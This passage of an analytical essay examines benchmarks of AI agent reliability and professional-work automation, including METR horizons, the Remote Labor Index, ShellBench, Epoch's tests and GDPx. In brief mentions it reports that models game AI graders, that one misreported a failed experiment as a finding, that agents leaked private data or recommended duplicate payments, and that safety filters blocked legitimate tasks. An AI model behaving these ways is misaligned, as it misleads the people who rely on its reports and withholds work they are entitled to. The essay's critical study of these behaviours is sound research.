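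The available data support part of this. Demirer and colleagues combined records of Claude use with lists of each occupation's tasks and found that the steps AI performs are adjacent more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to perform those whose neighbours it performed. A language model put the occupational tasks in order, which is a weakness, but the patterns also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These findings show that firms and workers are using AI for chains of adjacent steps, but not that any firm has yet crossed a threshold and suddenly reorganised.

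Across the economy, the change might still be gradual. Different kinds of work have different thresholds, and a hospital would cross its threshold long after an online retailer. Laws and professional rules may also require a human signature even after the threshold is crossed. But many firms buy the same few models, so a single upgrade could push many of them past their thresholds within months. Employment figures would show little sign of this beforehand, because the amount of human work falls only slowly before the threshold.

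Firms also have to know that a system is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, a firm would need to check about 300 outputs and find no failures. This assumes that the test cases resemble the firm's future work and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

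## Tests that repeat the same task

Most AI benchmarks give a system one attempt at each task and report the share of tasks it completes. That score doesn't show whether the system would fail the same tasks again. Suppose two systems each process 80% of the bookkeeper's forty monthly supplier invoices correctly. One always fails on the same eight suppliers, who send handwritten invoices. The other has a one in five chance of getting any given invoice wrong. If the bookkeeper uses the first system, she soon learns to pay those eight suppliers herself and leave the other 32 to the software. If she uses the second, she has to check all forty payments every month, because it will probably pay only about three suppliers correctly all twelve months of the year.

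Researchers can tell the consistent system from the erratic one by running each task several times. The repeat success rate, written pass^k, is the share of tasks that a system completes in all k attempts, while pass@k is the share it completes in at least one of them. Over three attempts, the consistent system scores 80% on both measures. The erratic system scores 51% on pass^3, because 0.8³ is 0.512, but 99% on pass@3.

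Pass@k is a fair measure of capability when someone can easily pick out the right answer, as when a program checks a mathematical proof. It is a poor measure of how well a system would pay suppliers, because a company can't pay an invoice three times and keep only the correct payment. Pass^k can't rise as attempts are added, so the same system will usually score lower over five attempts than over three.

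### The Princeton reliability study

The sceptics' claim that reliability has improved only modestly rests mainly on work at Princeton. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tried to measure each separately from accuracy, so that a weak agent could still count as reliable within its limits.

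Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. With five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The overall consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run.

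Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 tasks normally and 72 after someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9. Besides rewording instructions, the researchers made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the agent received.

Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent has good *calibration* if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The lawyer with a hundred AI-drafted briefs, one of them bad, needs discrimination. A system that reported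 99% confidence in every brief would have perfect calibration and a predictability score of 0.99, but she would still have to read them all to find the bad one.

Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as by issuing an incorrect refund, with how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall reliability score as the plain average of the other three dimensions. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

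The latest version of the study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran every task five times. The researchers took 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions that require web browsing and work with files. They took another 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, and left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

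Over those 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The dimensions moved differently:

| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Consistency of results | Low in all models; small models often matched or beat large ones |
| Tool failures and changed formats | Most models already near the maximum score |
| Reworded instructions | Large differences between models; modest improvement in the newest |
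| Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench; no clear gain on GAIA, and worse in some of the newest models |
| Safety | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common kind |

The wrong answer keys in τ-bench are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, consistency didn't reliably improve, although accuracy did. Predictability also improved, because agents no longer looked overconfident when their answers were right.

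The consistency formula, however, makes progress look slower than it would be for an employer. If an agent goes from completing a task 10% of the time to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, even though its chance of five successes in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 32. Many tasks presumably pass through this middle stage as models improve from never completing them to always completing them. The formula may also make small models look better than they are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but a small model can also score as consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

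The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks people give agents, and each τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The researchers used one software set-up per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. Where they could, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

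The authors point out that programmers widely use unreliable coding assistants because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Their findings are therefore much stronger evidence against automating work than against using AI to assist workers, and they have little bearing on how capable the best models could become.

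### Everyday tasks run three times

The newest repeated test, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), uses later models and more ordinary tasks. Its 100 tasks are based on more than ten million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants. An agent might have to choose a restaurant for four friends or reply to a clinic, using a folder of emails, calendars and receipts, some of them out of date. Twelve models attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five *harnesses*, the software that lets a model read files and take actions. The 53,100 runs took place in November 2026.

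OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. The other 26% or so it sometimes passed and sometimes failed under identical conditions. If it had had a 62.5% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 24% all three times. Astra is therefore closer to the consistent system in the invoice example than to the erratic one, though its results show a good deal of both patterns.

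A similar mixture appears in two other tests. MacAgentBench has 676 tasks on Apple computers, and a fixed script checks the results. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best set-up solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times. METR, the organisation behind the time horizons in the previous section, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours.

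| Test and system | Attempts per task | Always succeeded | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| ShellBench, average of all models and harnesses | 3 | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| MacAgentBench, best set-up | 4 | 59% | 27% | 15% |
| METR tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 | 6 | About a third | About a third | About a third |

The tasks in the "sometimes" column are the most troublesome for employers. They can stop delegating tasks that always fail, but a task that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing all three runs of a trial, and will then fail about one time in five in use.

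ShellBench also provides a real case of two models with nearly the same accuracy but different consistency. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 37.9% of single attempts in a harness called Hermes, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 38.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. But Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 21.3% of tasks all three times, compared with 13.7% for Muse Wonder Full. In Claude Code, Muse Wonder Full ended 19% of its runs without leaving any files. On MacAgentBench, too, performance depended on the software around the model. An agent with ready-made recipes for common chores scored 89.4% on tasks that matched a recipe, while a plain agent that used only the screen and mouse scored 55.9% on the same tasks. Help Net Security reports that the advantage disappeared on tasks without a recipe.

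ShellBench's strict marking lowers its scores. A run passes only if it meets every criterion on a list, typically seven or eight. In the restaurant task, the agents chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, because most of the others failed to name the files behind the decision. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. The strict mark is fairer when the user needs to check the answer, which an auditor does but someone choosing a restaurant mostly doesn't.

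Some of the inconsistency also comes from the marking. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the twelve models, marked 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human markers on 90% of a sample of individual criteria. When the researchers had it mark 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Such errors make a consistent agent look inconsistent, so Astra's true repeat success rate may be higher than 48.8%. MacAgentBench doesn't have this problem because a script did the marking, but its best set-up still had mixed results on more than a quarter of the tasks.

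In 15.7% of all ShellBench runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion, for example by recommending a duplicate payment or revealing a private calendar entry. Astra did so in 9.4% of its runs. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety one. Some of these criteria are only loosely about safety. In the tasks chosen for public release, the one that agents failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child failed it. Human markers also confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures that they rechecked. The 15.7% figure is a reasonable measure of how often a user would have found something important wrong or missing, but it overstates how often an agent did something dangerous.

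### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Unlike ShellBench, which compares models at one moment, METR's time horizons track them over several years. METR works out how long each task typically takes the people who succeed at it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. A ten-hour horizon refers to the time people take, and agents usually finish several times faster.

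The 80% horizon measures average success across tasks of a given length, not how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. An agent that always completed four fifths of the one-hour tasks and always failed the rest would have the same 80% horizon as an agent with an 80% chance of completing each one. GPT-5's results lie between these extremes, as it always completed about a third of the tasks, sometimes completed another third, and never completed the rest.

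METR's figures for three models show how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons are. They also provide a test of Ord's constant-hazard formula, which predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon that the formula predicts | 80% horizon that METR estimated | Ratio of METR's two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
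| Claude Opus 4.6 (estimate from February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At least 5.2 |

The formula was too optimistic for all three models. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic developed in early 2026, succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about three fifths as long as the formula predicts. The shortfall is larger if its true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. The Weibull curve from the previous section fits both the model's 50% and 80% horizons if the extra parameter is about 0.69, within the range Hamilton estimated for earlier models. The ratio of 14 for Opus 4.6 is probably too large, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March that lowered the model's 50% horizon to about 12 hours.

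Any 99% horizon is still an extrapolation. If the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview is exactly 16 hours, its 99% horizon is 14 minutes under the constant-hazard formula, about four minutes under the type of curve METR uses and about two minutes under the Weibull curve. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

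### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Long tasks are expensive to time because someone has to pay an expert to work on each one for days. When METR (2026) announced its enlarged task suite in January, it had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Once a model completes most of the tasks in the suite, its time horizon depends on the few it fails.

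The uncertainty is therefore very large for the best models. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May 2026, METR has warned that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

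The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also complicates comparisons of the two horizons, because GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely changes and a small gain in ability changes the estimate a lot.

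The tasks also don't resemble most jobs. The people METR times are like new hires who lack background knowledge of the project, and a program usually marks the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake, which bears directly on reliability. An agent can try again after crashing its program, but it may not recover money it pays to the wrong supplier. Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong, because a steady rise on well-defined software tasks is evidence about well-defined software work, but he is right that this evidence doesn't carry over automatically to accounting or law.

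METR has since tried to deal with some of these problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

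### Whether reliability is falling behind

Rabanser and colleagues find that reliability improves more slowly than capability. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. If METR is right, reliability improves as fast as capability but from a lower base.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons supports METR. It was roughly five to one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, and about the same for Mythos Preview a year later, though that model's 50% horizon is uncertain enough that the true gap could be wider. A fivefold gap is a little over two doublings. At a doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's chart, models would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in nine or ten months.

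Capability and reliability should also rise together, because small errors add up over a long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. In ShellBench, the models with the highest accuracy also repeated their successes most often. Astra's pass^3 score was 78% of its single-attempt score, compared with 45% for the small GPT-6 Luna.

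Evidence from real work points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI has published about its own staff's use of AI. He reports that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and the tasks may change as staff hand over harder ones. But if he is right, the 80% horizon on benchmark tasks is a poor guide to how soon an office could rely on the same model.

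Much of the disagreement between Princeton and METR comes from what they measure. METR's 80% horizon rises whenever an agent succeeds more often. The Princeton scores are meant to measure qualities separate from success rate, such as whether the agent behaves the same way each time. An agent could improve from 60% to 90% accuracy, and complete far more tasks five times out of five, while its failures stayed just as hard to predict. An employer would benefit from that improvement even if the Princeton reliability score barely changed.

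On current evidence, METR is probably right about how often agents succeed at well-defined software tasks, which weakens the argument that unreliability will hold back automation indefinitely. The Princeton study has the stronger case on whether agents can tell when they are wrong. Its evidence for a lag is clearest on GAIA's open-ended questions, where this ability, called discrimination, didn't improve noticeably over two years of releases. Better discrimination would let the lawyer read five briefs instead of a hundred. But the newest models in the study are older than GPT-6 Astra, so it can't rule out a recent improvement.

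## Tests on whole pieces of professional work

METR takes most of its tasks from software, and ShellBench imitates the errands people give a personal assistant. Since 2025, several organisations have tested whether AI agents can do other paid work from start to finish, such as producing floor plans, advertisements, contract reviews and research reports. Their results look contradictory. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on one of these tests, 21% on another and just under 10% on a third.

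### How the Remote Labor Index works

The most quoted test is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer needed, the finished work, and a record of how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects are very large.

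In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The agent receives a photograph and a table of measurements. It has to deliver a 3D model of the ring and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold, without asking the client anything.

Three human judges then compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's. The project passes if a majority decide that the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so an agent that models the ring well but leaves out the yellow-gold picture would probably fail.

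Scale Labs reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach when the test began, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative now that agents pass a larger share of projects and judges have to make more close decisions.

The researchers left out projects that require physical work, direct contact with a client (such as tutoring) or months of waiting for a result (such as improving a website's search ranking). The remaining projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications.

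### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, writing with 46 co-authors, described the agents of the time as performing "near the floor". The best score has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Limit of $30 per project |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork software |
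| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Limit of $150 per project, plus a reviewing agent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | "High effort" setting; Anthropic published the score |

Many reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give the July figure as 16.1%. That score covered 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The two organisations behind the test now both give 15.8%.

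The early failures were often crude. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the rejected work was below professional quality and 35.7% was incomplete or malformed, such as a video that stopped too soon or an empty folder. Some work failed in more than one way. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and finding data.

By July the failures had become subtler. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three pieces by Fable 5 that no client would have accepted as finished work: this ring, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and a floor plan for a bathroom renovation.

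The set-up also changed between October and July, so better models account for only part of the rise. In July each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The researchers also added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. They say this improved the results but don't say by how much.

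The July score is still a fair measure of what AI can do, since clients can buy the same models and add their own reviewing agent. But the reviewer matters for forecasts, because a developer can add one to an agent that lacks it only once. Any part of the rise that came from adding the reviewer won't recur with the next model.

The November score calls for more caution because it comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its own model. Scale Labs' staff judge the RLI and invite developers to have models evaluated, but it is unclear whether they judged this one. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) credits Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety beneath its chart of the result, but this may mean only that they created the test. The same comparison gives scores of 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Until it is clear who judged the model, the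 firmest evidence of progress is the roughly sixfold rise to 15.8% in about eight months.

### Why it matters who judges

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the pass mark until the judge matched human judges on four older systems, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two newer models.

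The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The AI judge overrated the two models by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3, but it still put the models in nearly the right order.

In one project, for example, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model that didn't match the picture. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the model and look at its geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges are weak at operating professional software for the same reason that the agents are.

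The reviewing agent, which was part of the new set-up, may also have contributed to the judge's error. The newer models revised their work until another AI approved of it, which could favour work that looks good to an AI over work that satisfies a client. If so, adding more AI review would make the error worse. The Center for AI Safety didn't test this, but the blogger TheZvi makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted.

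An error this large matters for the November score. An AI judge as lenient as this one would report about 41% for a model whose true rate was between 14 and 18%, in which case Fable 5.2 would be no better than Fable 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic used such a judge, but a score on this test means little unless readers know who marked it.

An employer that used a second AI to check the first one's work would save on human checkers, but on these results, more than half of the work the AI checker approved would be unacceptable. Even if it passed every acceptable project, 12 of every 18 GPT-5.5 projects it approved would be unacceptable.

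### A research institute tests its own work

Freelance projects come with a clear brief, which much of the work inside an organisation lacks. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tried to automate some of its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a February 2026 test in which Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, gave the best agents three tasks that Epoch staff had actually done. The agents failed all three. Ho predicted that agents would no longer fail these tasks by the end of the decade.

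Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff list what they would expect of a colleague's work and score the agent by the share of those requirements it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

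In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the problem, raised the limit and started again.

This failure would take a lot of effort to catch, because the report might look complete and its numbers might be correct. A reader would have to examine the experiment's settings to discover that its conclusion was wrong. The work would also score points for running the experiment and writing up the results, even though its main finding would mislead anyone who relied on it.

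Hong and colleagues say that all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had handed it in. The agents were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphics and asked to design a new one. It included too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

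The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents master, the average could stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of the institute's work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the RLI's projects. The two results are compatible because a model can do many separate design projects well and still fall short across the work of a research institute. But Epoch is a single small employer whose staff choose and mark the tasks, so its results may not apply to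 an insurer or an advertising agency.

### When the agent has to find the facts

In September 2025, a month before the RLI appeared, OpenAI released GDPval, a test on which AI did much better. It covers 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, one of which was to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals, and that the success rate of OpenAI's models in these comparisons had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year.

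A GDPval task gives the model everything it needs at the start. If someone turned the bookkeeper's monthly payments into such a task, the model would get the forty invoices, the list of suppliers and a page of instructions. At work, she has to remember that one supplier changed banks in March, find the email that confirms it, and notice that two invoices with different numbers are for the same delivery. Transformer points out that models did less well in occupations that depend on inferring what isn't stated or building up knowledge over time.

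Newer tests make the agent look for this information. GDPx, which the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, places agents in simulated workplaces in 11 fields and gives them up to eight hours per task. In one finance task, an investment fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the agent must find the facts it needs among about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

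The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% at about a third of the cost, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

These scores aren't quite the share of tasks that a model completed, though they are often described that way. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some fields use pass or fail and others give partial credit. SemiAnalysis averages three attempts and then gives all 11 fields equal weight, so the zeros in law and finance lower the total considerably. Without those two fields, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 14.7%.

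Safety filters lowered some scores too. AI companies use these filters to block requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and some legitimate tasks set them off. When SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model behaves as it should), GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first. SemiAnalysis attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. A blocked task is weak evidence of what a model is capable of, but a biology company that wants to use the model still doesn't get the task done.

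SemiAnalysis got its tasks from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI developers, so the companies that wrote the tasks also have a commercial interest in the results. A prominent test in which every model scores zero in law gives developers a reason to buy legal data. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose tasks passed its quality checks at the first attempt. Such checks can remove broken tasks, but they can't stop suppliers from choosing tasks that current models are known to fail. The results are therefore better evidence of which models are stronger than of how badly they do ordinary legal and financial work. Scale AI, which helped to create the RLI, also sells data to AI developers, but the RLI's projects came from freelancers who had already completed them.

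SemiAnalysis left government, property and insurance out of GDPx because it expects AI's first large revenues to come from other sectors. GDPx therefore concentrates on difficult, well-paid work, and its scores don't represent office work in general.

### Why the same model scores 10% and 65%

GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, 20.8% on the RLI and 9.6% on GDPx. Fable 5.1 scored 65% on Epoch's tasks and 8.5% on GDPx. Since these gaps are between scores for the same model, they reflect how the tests are built rather than differences in ability.

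| Test | What the agent receives | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Everything it needs, in the prompt | Experts prefer its work to a professional's or find it as good |
| Remote Labor Index | A brief and the client's files | The whole project is at least as good as the professional's |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A real task whose context it has to gather | Each requirement it meets |
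| GDPx | A simulated workplace, with thousands of files in finance | A pass or partial credit, depending on the field |

Partial credit makes the largest difference. Suppose a task has eight requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score with partial credit is 65%, but by the same pⁿ formula, applied to requirements instead of steps, it meets all eight only 3% of the time.

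AA-Briefcase, a test of 91 tasks from long office projects with information scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files, shows a gap of about that size. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 earned the most partial credit of any model in June 2026 but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the requirements on an updated version of the test. A headline could truthfully give either kind of figure as the best AI's result on office work.

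Partial credit is a fair measure of how useful a draft is if the user can easily see what is missing and add it, but the stricter mark is closer to what the user needs if a missing item would go unnoticed. The Decoder reports that weaker models tend to overlook files or produce unusable work, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only appear when someone combines several sources. As models improve, the remaining errors may become rarer but harder to find, so checking would still take a lot of work.

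Missing context explains only some of the low scores. Agents tested on the RLI receive the client's brief and files, yet GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects in October 2025. At that time, OpenAI's models were matching or beating professionals on about a third of GDPval's tasks. The RLI's projects are much longer, and many require the agent to operate design software and produce several files that fit together. In 14.8% of the failed projects, the files were inconsistent; for example, a house changed shape from one view to the next.

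Results also depend on the choice of tasks, so people can quote respectable tests to argue either that AI is almost ready for office work or that it is hopeless at it. In July 2026, the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on assignments from working professionals to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs by 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four.

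Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis criticised GDPval because the experts who marked a sample of its work agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two models on such a test may therefore mean very little. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Briefcase, now runs a version of GDPval that rates models against each other. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Opus 5 leads it with 1,861 points. This kind of rating has no upper limit and doesn't show whether a model meets a professional standard.

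### A low level and a steep trend

When the RLI appeared, the press used its results to judge how well AI can do people's work in general. Jones (2025) wrote in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the study suggested AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* called the results damning. The claim that AI fails at 97% of real work came from such reports.

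The figure was accurate for the best agent on this set of freelance projects in October 2025. About eight months later, the best agent failed 84% of them, and Anthropic now puts the failure rate at 59%. But people still quote the old figure. On 8 November 2026, a reader commented under Epoch AI's article that the best agent on the RLI achieved 2.5%. Even Epoch's reference page, *Remote Labor Index*, still described the scores as "in the low single-digit percentages" on 18 November. Anyone who quotes a result from this test should give its date and the name of the model.

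If the latest score is right, the best automation rate has risen about sixteenfold in a little over a year, which is a doubling roughly every three months, as Hinchcliffe also calculates. He warns against projecting this forward. The score can't keep doubling, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and another would take it past 100%. The share of projects that fail is a more sober measure of the same progress. It has fallen by about 40%, so most of the original failures remain, although "sixteenfold" makes the progress sound nearly complete.

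The remaining projects may also be harder for AI for reasons unrelated to their length. METR's time horizons are based on the finding that agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in the RLI but found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects became longer. Agents could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly. We therefore can't use time horizons to predict when agents will be able to do the rest of this work.

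For the companies' predictions, the trend in scores matters more than the level. Sceptics can no longer argue, as they could in October 2025, that agents are nowhere near doing paid projects alone in design, audio and similar digital work. But Suleyman's forecast also covered lawyers and accountants, and the RLI contains little of what they do. In GDPx, which includes law and finance, the best models scored zero or close to it nine months before August 2027, the latest date his forecast allows. Those tasks are much harder than the average office task, so his forecast could be nearer the truth for short, self-contained work of the kind in GDPval, but it looks badly wrong for long assignments in which the professional has to find out what matters.

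None of these tests measures superhuman ability. A project counts towards the RLI's automation rate if it's as good as work that typically sold for $200, and a project ten times better would count the same.

### Why 41% of projects is not 41% of jobs

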